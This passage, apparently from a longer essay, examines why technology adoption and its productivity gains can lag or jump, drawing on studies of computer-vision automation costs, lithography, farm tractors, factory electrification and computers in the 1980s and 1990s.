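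Because the success rates of the steps multiply, a repair to one step also helps more when the others are reliable. Suppose one of the 20 steps succeeds only half the time, and engineers raise it to 99%. If the other 19 steps each succeed 95% of the time, the success rate of the whole job rises from 19% to 37%. If they each succeed 99.9% of the time, it rises from 49% to 97%, a gain more than twice as large. The effect of a repair in an early trial may therefore be a poor guide to its effect later.

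Kremer proposed the theory to explain why small differences in workers' skill could produce huge differences in income between countries. He supported it with facts that fit it but did not test it directly. The two assumptions that matter for technology are that mistakes are independent and that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs do not equal one good one. But if someone can spot a failed step and easily repeat it, a 95% success rate means about 5% more work, and nearly every job eventually succeeds. Low reliability is therefore a bottleneck mainly where mistakes are hard to notice or impossible to undo.

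Kremer also considered production in stages, using Rembrandt's workshop as an example. One assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if the work so far was acceptable. The best workers do the last stages because a mistake there destroys more finished work. For the same reason, an unreliable machine might be adopted first for the early stages of a job, and adoption would then stall well before it covered the whole job.

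One weak step does not have to hold back a whole economy. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models an economy in which production inputs depend on each other but consumers can easily substitute one final good for another. A problem anywhere in a production chain can cut that chain's output substantially, but GDP depends disproportionately on the most productive goods. Applied to adoption, this suggests that users may get around a bottleneck by switching to a product without it.

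### Why many jumps can add up to a slow climb

If firms' obstacles disappear at different times, sudden jumps in use at individual firms can add up to slow national growth, as the local switches to hybrid corn did. But if all the firms are waiting for the same law, total use can jump as soon as it passes.

When cost is the obstacle, adoption usually spreads gradually, because firms differ in how much they would save. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) measured these differences for computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks in American businesses that computer vision might do, such as checking that hospital trays contain the right items. They surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate a system would need to be, estimated what that system would cost over five years, and compared this with the cost of the workers'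 time.

A hypothetical small bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, so a camera system could save it about $14,000 a year. But in the main estimate, a system costs $1,765,000 to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain, before any spending on data or computing. Svanberg and colleagues found that automation would be cost-effective for only 23% of the wages that firms spend on vision tasks. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, estimates that 80% of vision tasks could technically be automated. It attributes the gap to the cost of customising a general system for each use.

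Customisation costs and savings vary, so a price cut is unlikely to open the whole market at once. Some vision tasks would not be worth automating even for $1,000, while others would justify more than $100 million. If the break-even prices were spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold fall in cost would bring in another fifth of the wages, or about 6 percentage points a year if costs halved annually. The paper's simulation, which uses the actual spread, gives a peak of 6 to 8%. No change to a single cost assumption, including an 80% cut in engineering costs, raised the 23% above 33%. Free data, free computing and a small engineering team together raised it to 49%.

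The jump is much larger if firms can share a system. With one system per task for the whole American economy, automation would be cost-effective for tasks that account for 88% of the wages. These estimates date from January 2024 and use 2022 wages and 2023 computing prices. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, also covers the option of automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people.

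| Who shares a system | Wages worth automating, 2024 study | Wages worth automating, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, each firm builds its own | 23% | 10.8% |
| All firms in the economy | 88% | 99.6% |

The studies use different cost models, so the lower firm-level figure in 2026 does not mean that automation became less attractive. In the newer study, sharing systems within a narrow industry is enough to reach 96.7%. The cost of building a separate system for each firm is therefore a nearly universal obstacle, and removing it opens most of the market to automation.

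It is less clear how suddenly that could happen, because both studies estimate what would be profitable, not what firms would do. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that shared systems would spread quickly. Firms may refuse to release the images needed for training, a system that reads X-rays for broken bones may not read ultrasounds for cancer, and signing up thousands of customers is expensive. In their simulation, the full potential takes decades to arrive if the reach of shared systems grows by 5% a year, but much of it arrives within a decade if the reach grows by 20% a year.

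Both studies also assume that most uses require fine-tuning, or extra training for a particular task. A general model that could do the work without it would remove much of the cost for many firms at once. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but thought such models were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely, partly because progress in general models seemed to be slowing. That judgement is nearly three years old, and it is the part of the study most likely to have been made outdated by later progress in AI.

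The newer study also weakens the O-ring model's all-or-nothing picture. Of the 10.8% of wages that would be worth automating firm by firm, 8.4 percentage points come from partial automation, where people do what the system cannot. For a simple yes-or-no decision, a small system saves about 80% of the human time and a much larger one saves 91%. For sorting images into 500 categories, the small system saves 35% and the larger one 75%. Where people can finish the work, firms do not have to wait for near-perfect accuracy, so adoption can start earlier and rise more gradually.

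### Whether the old technology can still improve

A missing piece delays a new technology for longer if the old one keeps improving. Adner and Kapoor therefore ask of any substitution whether the new technology is held up by its complements, the other products that users need alongside it, and whether the old technology, with its own complements, can still improve.

Their ten generations of lithography equipment show how these questions interact. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. The smallest feature it can print is

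smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes the lens, and k₁ depends mostly on the mask and the resist. New generations often used a shorter wavelength, which could require new masks and resists. Engineers could improve the old generation by enlarging its lens or lowering k₁.

Adner and Kapoor classed a new generation as waiting for complements if a leading trade journal had published an above-average number of articles on its mask and resist problems. They classed an old generation as still improving if its resolution rose substantially after the new one went on sale. They measured the pace of substitution as the number of years from a generation's first sale until it outsold the previously dominant one.

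| Complements for the new machine | Old machine | Predicted pace | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Near its limit | Fastest | Four generations took over in three years on average |
| Ready | Still improving | Intermediate | One generation took over in seven years |
| Missing | Near its limit | Very slow, then very fast | Two generations never took over |
| Missing | Still improving | Slowest | Three generations, averaging over 11 years, one of which had not taken over at all |

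The DUV 248 generation, named after its 248-nanometre ultraviolet light, took 11 years. It went on sale in 1988, but existing resists did not work at that wavelength, and chemists needed several years to develop a new kind. Conference papers on the problem peaked in 1994, and sales took off as the number of papers fell. Meanwhile, the older I-line machines improved. A new type of mask shrank their smallest feature from 500 to 350 nanometres, or 30%. That was nearly as much as the 32% reduction expected from moving from I-line's 365-nanometre light to 248 nanometres with the same lens and k₁. Solving the resist problem earlier would have helped DUV 248, but a forecaster could not have predicted when it would take over from the date of the solution alone.

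The row with missing complements and an old machine near its limit matters most to anyone expecting a sudden break. The predicted burst of adoption did not occur there. Electron-beam and X-ray machines went on sale in 1976 and 1978, but both lacked suitable resists. Before anyone solved that problem, another new generation, G-line, arrived. It could use existing masks and resists, and it quickly replaced the old projection machines. Adner and Kapoor call the old machines' earlier dominance a "resilience illusion" because it rested on their rivals' problems rather than their own strength. This reading is reasonable but draws on only two cases, both with the same old technology. A forecaster watching resists for electron beams would have correctly seen that projection machines were vulnerable but would have expected the wrong technology to replace them.

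The framework is also easier to apply in hindsight. The measure of improvement in the old machines includes all the gains engineers made after the new ones went on sale, which nobody could have known at the time. The industry experts Adner and Kapoor interviewed agreed with the classifications, but they were also judging in hindsight.

### Telling a bottleneck from an immature product

Setting aside its complements, each new generation of lithography was better than the old one as soon as it went on sale. Economic historians disagree about whether the same was true of the farm tractor. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought far more of them in the later decades. The historian Sally Clarke calculated that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but had not. This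 gap looks like evidence of an obstacle, such as a lack of credit.

But Manuelli and Seshadri reproduced the delay without any such obstacle. In their model, farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractor time, horse time, labour and land each year, and can rent as much of each as they like. Nobody has to borrow to buy a machine or own enough land to make full use of it. Manuelli and Seshadri took prices, wages and tractor quality as given, estimating quality from the prices and features of nearly all the tractor models sold between 1919 and 1955.

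Farm wages strongly affected when tractors replaced horses, which needed more labour. Wages stagnated from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Only that last rise made horses less profitable than tractors.

The model still cannot show that there was no bottleneck, because a missing piece may be part of what it measures as quality. Manuelli and Seshadri say they set aside any frictions that explain the prices or the possibly slow improvement of tractors. They ask only whether farmers adopted sensibly given the tractors on sale. If manufacturers were slow to solve one crucial design problem, the delay would appear in the model as low quality followed by higher quality, not as a friction. The model also treats manufacturers' high profit margins like high production costs, so weak competition could have delayed tractors without counting as an obstacle.

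Gross provides evidence of such a design problem in early tractors, which could not drive between rows of corn without destroying the crop. According to a 1922 study, they could do 77% of field operations for common grains but only 38% for row crops. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the work it could not do, and five or six horses could run the whole farm without one, so buying a tractor replaced almost no horses. This is close to the fixed-proportions case, since mechanizing more of the ploughing was worth little while the other jobs still required the full team.

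The missing piece was a tractor with high clearance and adjustable wheels, which International Harvester began selling as the Farmall in 1925. Growth in adoption then moved from wheat-growing counties to corn-growing ones, which a general rise in quality or wages would not easily explain. A national index of average tractor quality can hide this bottleneck, because earlier tractors were good on wheat farms but nearly useless on corn farms.

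The bottleneck explains only part of the delay. Gross estimates that if early tractors had spread as quickly in corn regions as in wheat regions, the Midwest would have had about 26% more tractors in 1930. Many farms would still have used horses, and the wage increases of the 1940s would still have sped up the switch. Adoption can therefore accelerate sharply even when no bottleneck is removed, if the cost of the old method rises fast enough.

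Adoption within separate groups of users is more informative than the total curve. A bottleneck is likely if adoption is fast where the suspected piece is present or unnecessary, and close to zero where it is missing. It also helps to ask non-adopters what they would still need after buying the product. The 1922 study shows that someone could have done this for tractors three years before the Farmall. But identifying the missing piece would not have shown when it would arrive. International Harvester's executives had voted in 1921 to stop funding the Farmall project, and it survived only because the company's president had set money aside.

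## Factory electrification from the 1880s to the 1930s

American manufacturers began driving machines with electric motors around 1883. Motors made up less than 5% of factories' power capacity in 1899, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity grew slowly for most of this period, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. The spread of motors was much easier to predict than their effect on productivity. Economists often use the case to show that a technology can take decades to raise productivity because it first needs complementary investment, meaning spending on buildings, training or reorganisation. The standard account comes from the energy analyst Warren Devine and the economic historians Gavin Wright and Paul David. David also developed the threshold model.

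### Line shafts, group drive and unit drive

In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned metal shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. As Devine recounts in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the whole system turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. Between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power went into turning the shafts. If a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

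The first factories to adopt electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, through the same shafts and belts as before. The change let the mill use power from a dam upriver.

Group drive replaced the long shafts with short ones, each with its own motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors and 5,260 feet of shafting in the early 1890s, or about 120 feet per motor. A department could run while the others stood idle, and its shaft could point in any direction. But the machines within a department still had to line up along the shaft.

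Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved straight through the factory. Cranes could travel through the space that belts had filled. New factories could have a single storey, skylights and lighter walls, because the building no longer had to support heavy shafting.

Unit drive also saved energy. Tests at the US Government Printing Office found that 13 presses used 12% less electricity per impression with individual motors than when driven as a group, and over 40% less when only five were running. But energy made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%. Better layouts could save far more, because moving materials took over 20% of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 estimate that Damron (2025) cites in *Gains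 from factory electrification*. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These manufacturers had chosen to describe their results at engineering meetings, so their gains were probably larger than average.

A new building was not always necessary. The Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into its existing one. But the owner of a factory designed around shafts usually had to rebuild or redesign much of it to get the full benefit.

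### What an adoption curve would have predicted

Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives the capacity of electric motors and of the engines and water wheels that drove machines directly. To fit a Fisher–Pry substitution curve, a forecaster needs only the ratio of electric to other capacity at two dates. In 1919, factories had 15.6 million horsepower of electric motors and 13.8 million of engines and water wheels driving machines directly, a ratio of 1.13. By 1929 the ratio was 3.63, or 3.2 times as high. The curve's speed, b, is therefore ln(3.2) divided by ten years, or about 0.12 per year.

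| Year | Electric share of factory power capacity | Speed (b) over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | – |
| 1899 | 4.8% | 0.29 |
| 1909 | 24.7% | 0.19 |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 0.12 |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 0.12 |

From 1899 to 1919, the speed averaged about 0.155. Rounding the shares to 5%, 50% and 80% gives 0.15 before 1919 and 0.14 after, which makes the growth look steadier than it was. Either way, adoption did not speed up in the 1920s.

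A forecaster who extended the curve through the two latest figures would have done badly at first and very well by 1919:

| Figures used | Forecast for 1909 | Forecast for 1919 | Forecast for 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 and 1899 | 48% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1899 and 1909 | – | 68% | 93% |
| 1909 and 1919 | – | – | 80% |
| Actual share | 25% | 53% | 78% |

The same method would have greatly underestimated productivity growth in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) uses total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In manufacturing, it grew by 0.7% a year from 1889 to 1909, 0.2% from 1909 to 1919, 5.3% from 1919 to 1929, and just under 2% from then until 1937. At the 1889 to 1909 rate, it would have risen by about 7% over the 1920s, but it rose by about 68%. According to Devine's figures, factories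 produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital.

The adoption curve gave no warning of this because a motor's horsepower counted the same whether the motor turned a long shaft or a single machine. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on group and unit drive, so Devine had to infer from technical journals, textbooks, machine designs and average motor sizes that unit drive became the most common method only after the First World War.

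Measuring electrification by horsepower also exaggerates its spread. Under unit drive, each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive. If a factory with 100 horsepower of steam and 100 horsepower of motors in group drive moves its electric machines to unit drive and now needs 500 horsepower of motors, its electric share rises from 50% to 83%, although no machine has switched from steam to electricity. Some of the measured growth in the 1920s therefore came from the change to unit drive, and the number of machines running on electricity must have grown more slowly than the curve suggests.

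### What observers knew in 1900, 1910 and 1919

According to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, a summary of David's work, an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making firms more efficient. Engineers were better informed. In 1891 H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to adopt group drive and pointed out that a printing house could already do without shafts entirely. By 1899 the Printing Office's chief electrician reported that individual motors saved power and raised output. However, printers had special reasons to want clean, steady, easily controlled power, so their experience was weak evidence about other industries.

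Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines*, notes that electricity could hardly compete with steam on energy costs where steam was already established. Its early appeal was more social than economic, because people hoped small motors would revive craft shops and reverse the concentration of industry in large factories. In the United States, motors instead became part of mass production. A forecaster in 1900 who shared the hope of a craft revival could have predicted the spread of motors correctly but been wrong about their main effect.

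By 1904 most engineers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, and one of them, G. S. Dunn, was confident that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. Unit drive did spread, but much more slowly than Dunn expected. In 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought it was hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the details of a plant.

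An observer in 1910 could have identified at least two remaining obstacles to factory electrification. Most machine tools had been designed for belts, and the engineer F. B. Duncan had argued in 1904 that they needed a complete redesign around the motor. Cheap utility power was also scarce. In 1909, 64% of motor capacity ran on electricity that factories generated themselves, which many small firms could not afford to do.

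In 1919 the conditions looked much better. Utilities now powered 57% of motor capacity, unit drive had been working in some plants for two decades, and the war had cut off the supply of immigrant labour. But output per unit of capital was 18% lower than in 1909, and output per hour had grown by only about 1% a year. The economist John Kendrick published these productivity estimates in 1961, so an observer in 1919 would not have had them. The observer also could not have known that Congress would keep immigration low or that firms would build so many new factories.

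### Why the gains came in the 1920s

Cheaper power was one cause. David and Wright stress that utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17. Steam turbines had made large central power stations economical, and longer transmission lines let each station serve a wider area. State regulation also helped by freeing most utilities from control by individual towns and making regional networks easier to finance. Utilities' generating capacity grew from about 5,200 megawatts in 1912 to 12,700 in 1920 and 29,800 in 1929.

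Better electricity supply cannot by itself explain when productivity surged. Devine's figures imply that motors running on purchased electricity rose from 9% of factory power capacity in 1909 to 30% in 1919 and 50% in 1929. The share grew by about the same amount in both decades, but productivity surged only in the second.

Another obstacle was that old factories were still worth running. Suppose a steam-driven factory costs $100,000 a year to run, including $80,000 in wages. A new electric factory with a better layout would cost $80,000 a year to run, including $60,000 in wages, plus $25,000 a year in interest and depreciation. The owner can't recover the money already spent on the old factory, so he compares $100,000 with $105,000 and keeps it. A firm that needs an additional factory has to pay for a building in any case, so it chooses the electric design. An investment boom like that of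 the 1920s can therefore spread new layouts quickly, even if no one scraps an old factory.

Higher wages can also make rebuilding worthwhile for existing owners. If wages in the example rise by half, the old factory costs $140,000 a year and the new one $135,000. Industrial workers' actual hourly wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Immigration from Europe had averaged more than a million people a year before 1914, but the war interrupted it and laws passed by 1924 kept it from recovering.

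David and Wright argue that the 1920s were exceptional because these changes in power and labour came together. Industries that improved more in output per worker also tended to improve more in output per unit of capital. David and Wright therefore reject the idea that firms simply replaced expensive workers with machines, which would have raised output per worker but lowered output per unit of capital. They explain the pattern partly by the steadier flow of materials, which kept both people and machines busier. Breakdowns were also more disruptive in such factories, so reliable long-term employees became more valuable just as employers were raising their hiring standards.

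The evidence for a widespread cause is strong. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups during the 1920s, and David and Wright found that capital productivity rose more where electrification had advanced further. The evidence is weaker that the labour market mattered as much as David and Wright believe, or that it made electrification more productive. Comparisons between industries in a single decade cannot separate changes that affected all of them at once. Assembly lines and professional management were also spreading, and the growth-accounting studies that Damron reviews attribute only a quarter to a half of the decade's manufacturing productivity growth to electrification.

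Part of the jump may also have been delayed progress. David and Wright suggest that the war held back investment in unit drive, leaving more to catch up on afterwards. Productivity growth averaged about 2.7% a year from 1909 to 1929, well below 5.3% but still nearly four times the average for 1889 to 1909.

### Faster followers: Britain and Japan

Britain's electricity at first came from many small local suppliers. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, electricity's share of factory power had essentially caught up with the American share. Manufacturing productivity also grew faster from 1929 to 1937 than from 1924 to 1929, as one would expect if a lack of cheap purchased power had been holding it back. David and Wright attribute the rapid catch-up to Britain being a follower that could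 install a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. A forecaster in Britain in 1929 also had an advantage over an American forecaster in 1910, because the grid that factories needed was already under construction.

Britain's catching up in adoption did not bring the same gain in productivity. In British manufacturing, total factor productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% in 1924–37, far below the American rate in the 1920s. Electricity and wages alone do not easily explain this gap, since real wages in manufacturing rose by about 4.5% a year in both countries between 1913 and 1924. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, an earlier version of their essay, also point to schooling. American employers could hire high-school graduates who learned new routines easily, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining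 without an adequate replacement. That may be right, but Britain also had an overvalued currency and was losing export markets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of schools.

Japan's age of steam was much shorter. Its cotton spinners were using electric power by 1903, and they moved from group to unit drive in the 1920s as Japanese firms produced more small motors. By 1930 the switch to electric power was more complete in Japan than in the United States, according to the economist Ryoshin Minami, whose work David and Wright draw on. Many small weaving workshops had never been able to afford steam, so they went straight from hand looms to electric ones, with no steam plant to wear out first. Small match factories survived competition from large firms by buying machines that small motors could drive. In Japan, electricity therefore partly fulfilled the early hope that it would help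 small workshops.

Minami's estimates show Japanese manufacturing productivity growing by 2.2% a year from 1908 to 1920, 4.3% in the 1920s and 2.2% again in the 1930s. This resembles the American pattern, but the jump is smaller. An older set of estimates shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright prefer Minami's because they adjust for working hours and for how fully factories used their capital. The evidence for how much productivity Japan gained from electrification is therefore weaker than the evidence that it electrified quickly.

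### Evidence from counties and individual mills

The main challenge to the standard account is that reorganising a factory may not have taken very long. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, studied American industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early transmission lines were short, so factories near hydroelectric plants got cheap power first. Industries that already used a lot of energy stood to gain most. The researchers therefore compared the gap between heavy and light energy users in counties near hydroelectric plants with the gap in other counties.

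Gains in output per worker were visible by 1900. By 1920, being within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant had raised productivity about 10% more in a fairly energy-intensive industry than in one that used little energy. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the industries that benefited also had more capital per worker and a different mix of occupations. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without accounting for location, they found the familiar long delay in productivity gains. As with hybrid corn, slow national progress could hide fast local change, here in places with cheap power.

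These results weaken the claim that factories needed decades to learn how to use electricity. They do much less to explain the national productivity surge of the 1920s, because the method removes any change that affected all industries or all counties equally, such as the end of mass immigration. If the lack of cheap power had been the only obstacle, national productivity should also have responded in the 1910s, when purchased power was spreading just as fast.

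Damron followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, which made it possible to compare the same mill before and after it electrified. Relative to mills that did not electrify, output per worker rose by 10% and total factor productivity by 9%. Extra horsepower and machinery explained little of the gain. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were considerably more productive than those that also used steam or water power. Damron concludes that reorganisation was important, although the records do not describe the mills' layouts. The comparison between fully and partly electrified mills is also weaker evidence, because better-run mills may have been more likely to electrify fully.

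If switching to electricity raised productivity by 9% wherever it happened, the 25-percentage-point rise in electricity's share of factory power during the 1920s would have raised manufacturing productivity by only about 2%, far less than the national surge. This is a rough calculation from one industry, and reorganisation may have offered more elsewhere. In other North Carolina industries, electrified factories produced over 30% more per worker than the rest, but the difference was smaller when Damron followed the same factories over time. New factories, and older ones that had electrified years earlier and then changed their layouts, may account for some of the gap between the 2% and the national surge. Causes other than electricity would have to account for the rest.

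The North Carolina records also contain evidence of more than one bottleneck. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than distant ones, but those 30 to 70 kilometres away were not, which is consistent with supply limiting adoption. But mills with water power were slower to switch than mills with steam, probably because their owners had already sunk money into dams and wheels. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships and individual owners, mostly because they had more capital. A new power line could therefore lead many well-financed steam-powered mills to electrify quickly but have little immediate effect on nearby water-powered mills.

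## Computers and the delayed productivity gain

Economists became interested in the slow payoff from factory electrification partly because computers seemed to be following the same pattern. In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox. American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. A forecaster in 1987 had to judge whether the gains were late or would never come, and the productivity figures were compatible with both.

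### Too few computers, bad statistics or poor use

There may have been too few computers to affect productivity much. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews the common explanations, starting with this one. David and Wright report figures that support it for the early years. Computers and other office machinery provided 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. Their share of the whole economy was much smaller. Daniel Sichel estimated that computer hardware earned about 0.9% of GDP and software 0.7%. Between 1987 and 1993 these inputs grew by roughly 17% and 15% a year, so together they added only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth (0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 = 0.26).

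David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, accepts this arithmetic but points out that a small stock of computers can explain only why computers added little, not why productivity growth fell so sharply. Growth in total factor productivity dropped from about 1.4% a year in 1929–66 to 0.04% in 1966–89.

Bad statistics could explain only some of the collapse. Statisticians estimate real output by dividing sales by a price index, so an index that overstates inflation hides growth. In the mid-1990s a US government commission concluded that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. David calculated that a slowdown of 0.3 to 0.8 points would remain even if errors of 0.6 to 1.1 points had affected output after 1966 and none had affected it before. The shift towards industries with hard-to-measure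 output, such as finance and construction, accounted for at most 12% of the slowdown in output per hour.

Firms may also have used computers badly. During the 1980s, general-purpose personal computers replaced machines built for a single job, such as dedicated word processors. Office workers could typeset their own reports and draw charts, but David argues that this did little to change how groups of people worked together. Many firms used personal computers largely as terminals for their existing central computer, much as early factories had added electric motors to their existing shafts. David adds that firms may have been sensible to start with whatever required the least reorganisation, and that nobody had the figures to tell whether this was a mistake.

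### The comparison with the dynamo

In his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer", David proposed that the gains were late because the economy was still early in a long transition. Computerisation in the late 1980s had progressed about as far as factory electrification had around 1900, two decades before manufacturing productivity surged.

Simple arithmetic supports the idea of a lag. Suppose a new method cuts a firm's unit costs by 30%, and a share D of firms has adopted it. Average unit cost is then 1 − 0.3D, and productivity grows at this rate:

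productivity growth = 0.3 × (yearly rise in D) / (1 − 0.3D)

If D follows a logistic curve with a speed of 0.5, productivity grows by about 1.4% a year when a tenth of firms have adopted and 4.4% when half have. David cites a similar result, that a cost-saving technology raises productivity growth most only after adoption passes the halfway mark. In the logistic example, every adopter gains equally and at once. If firms needed time to reorganise, the peak would come even later.

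David later compared how fast the two technologies spread. The share of factory power that came from motors driving individual tools and machines rose by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and the share of equipment services that came from computers rose by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. The match is less impressive than it looks, because David extrapolated the 1997 share, about 38%, from growth between 1990 and 1992, and started from the 0.56% that computers alone provided in 1979. Starting from the 1.5% that all office machinery provided gives about 20% a year.

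Critics doubted the comparison was useful. The economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt replied that "the long run" was too vague a date for anyone managing an economy, and that the transition might continue indefinitely as new adjustment problems replaced old ones. Triplett objected that computer prices were falling much faster than electricity prices ever had. David answered with Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9% a year in 1987–93, compared with 7.0% for electricity in 1899–1948. He also thought the pace of the transition depended more on how easily firms could change everything around the computer than on prices.

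By 1999 some commentators were using the dynamo to predict what computers would do next, and David and Wright warned against it. People could use the history of electrification to show that disappointment with computers around 1990 had been premature, but not to predict how fast computers would spread or whether a productivity surge would ever come. Both depended on decisions that firms and governments had not yet made.

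### The revival of 1995–2004

A surge in productivity had already begun. American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year from about 1995 to 2004, then at roughly half that rate over the following decade. In January 2000, David still thought the improvement might be temporary.

A forecaster who expected computers to follow the same timetable as electric motors would have predicted the computer productivity surge ten years too late. Motors provided 4.8% of factory power in 1899, and their productivity surge began 20 years later. Office machinery provided 4.9% of equipment services in 1985, so the same delay would have put the computer surge at 2005 to 2015. The actual surge ran from 1995 to 2005.

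*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) describes the consensus that economists had reached by the early 2000s, some 13 years after Solow's remark. Making information technology was the dominant source of growth in total factor productivity in the mid-1990s and early 2000s, and making it and investing in it together accounted for over a quarter of economic growth. Economists found only limited evidence of wider spillovers to the firms that used it. In the 1920s, by contrast, productivity growth had sped up in almost every branch of manufacturing.

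Better statistics also helped to resolve the paradox. In 1996 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis changed how it calculated real output, which better captured the shift towards computers, and in 1999 it began to count software as investment. Anyone checking a 1987 forecast after these changes would have had to use figures compiled differently from those available when the forecast was made.

David was therefore right that weak productivity figures in the late 1980s did not show that computers had failed. The later slowdown does not count heavily against him either, since manufacturing productivity growth also fell after 1929. But the revival is weak evidence for his explanation that users needed time to reorganise, because so much of it came from computer producers. Studies of individual users test that explanation better.

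### Why the sites with most to gain switched last

In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) use "co-invention" to mean the work users must do to make a technology valuable. After a manufacturer invents a computer system, each customer has to develop its own software, job descriptions and procedures around it.

One study examined the move from mainframes to client-server systems. A mainframe is a large central computer that runs nearly all of an organisation's programs. A client-server system divides the work between desktop computers and more powerful machines on the same network. In the late 1980s many technologists expected a quick switch, because the new systems were supposed to combine the power of a mainframe with the convenience of a personal computer.

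Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60% of the country's large-scale computer users. By the end of 1994, 7,515 of them (60%) had added hardware that could act as a server, or 5,316 (42%) under a stricter definition of a server. Only 1,857 (15%) had removed their last mainframe. These are minimum figures because 2,549 sites left the sample during the study.

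The order in which sites switched was more revealing. Users at sites with complex systems, such as those that handled bank transactions or reservations, were the most frustrated with their mainframes and had the most to gain from switching. These sites should have switched first if benefits determined the order, but last if the cost of co-invention did, because so many jobs and procedures depended on their old systems.

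Scientific and engineering sites, whose calculations affected few office procedures, adopted servers early, while banks, insurers and state governments adopted them late. Raising the share of software written in-house by 25 percentage points lengthened the expected wait for a first server by 10 to 15% at sites with complex systems, but changed it by less than 3% at sites with simple ones.

Bresnahan and Greenstein also tested two popular explanations for delay, that computer makers had locked in their customers and that firms' own computer departments resisted change. Sites with close ties to their mainframe's manufacturer started later, as did complex sites with a lot of in-house software. If lock-in or resistance were lasting obstacles, both groups should also have been slower to remove their last mainframe, but neither clearly was. The evidence on removal is weaker because so few sites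 had finished by 1994. Bresnahan and Greenstein also inferred the cost of co-invention from the kinds of software a site used rather than measuring it directly.

Early adopters of client-server systems were thus the users who could switch easily, and their speed was a poor guide to everyone else's. In the threshold model, the cost of adoption has to include reorganisation, which can vary between users far more than the price of the machine. A cheaper server would have removed only part of this obstacle, and each site had to handle the rest itself. All sites got some help as better programming tools came on the market and more programmers learned the new systems. The delay between adding servers and cutting mainframe capacity shortened during the period.

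### Returns that grow over several years

If firms need years to reorganise around computers, the return on a computer should be larger over a long period than over a short one. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested this in *Computing Productivity* (2003), using data on 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. They worked out how much of each firm's output growth its labour and ordinary capital could explain, then compared the rest with the growth of the firm's computer capital, measuring both over periods of one to seven years.

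Computers added about as much to output as they cost over one year, which is a normal return, and up to five times as much over five to seven years. If computers cost a firm 1% of its output each year and it expands its stock of them by 20% a year, the expansion adds 0.2 percentage points to annual output growth at a normal return and 1 point at five times that return.

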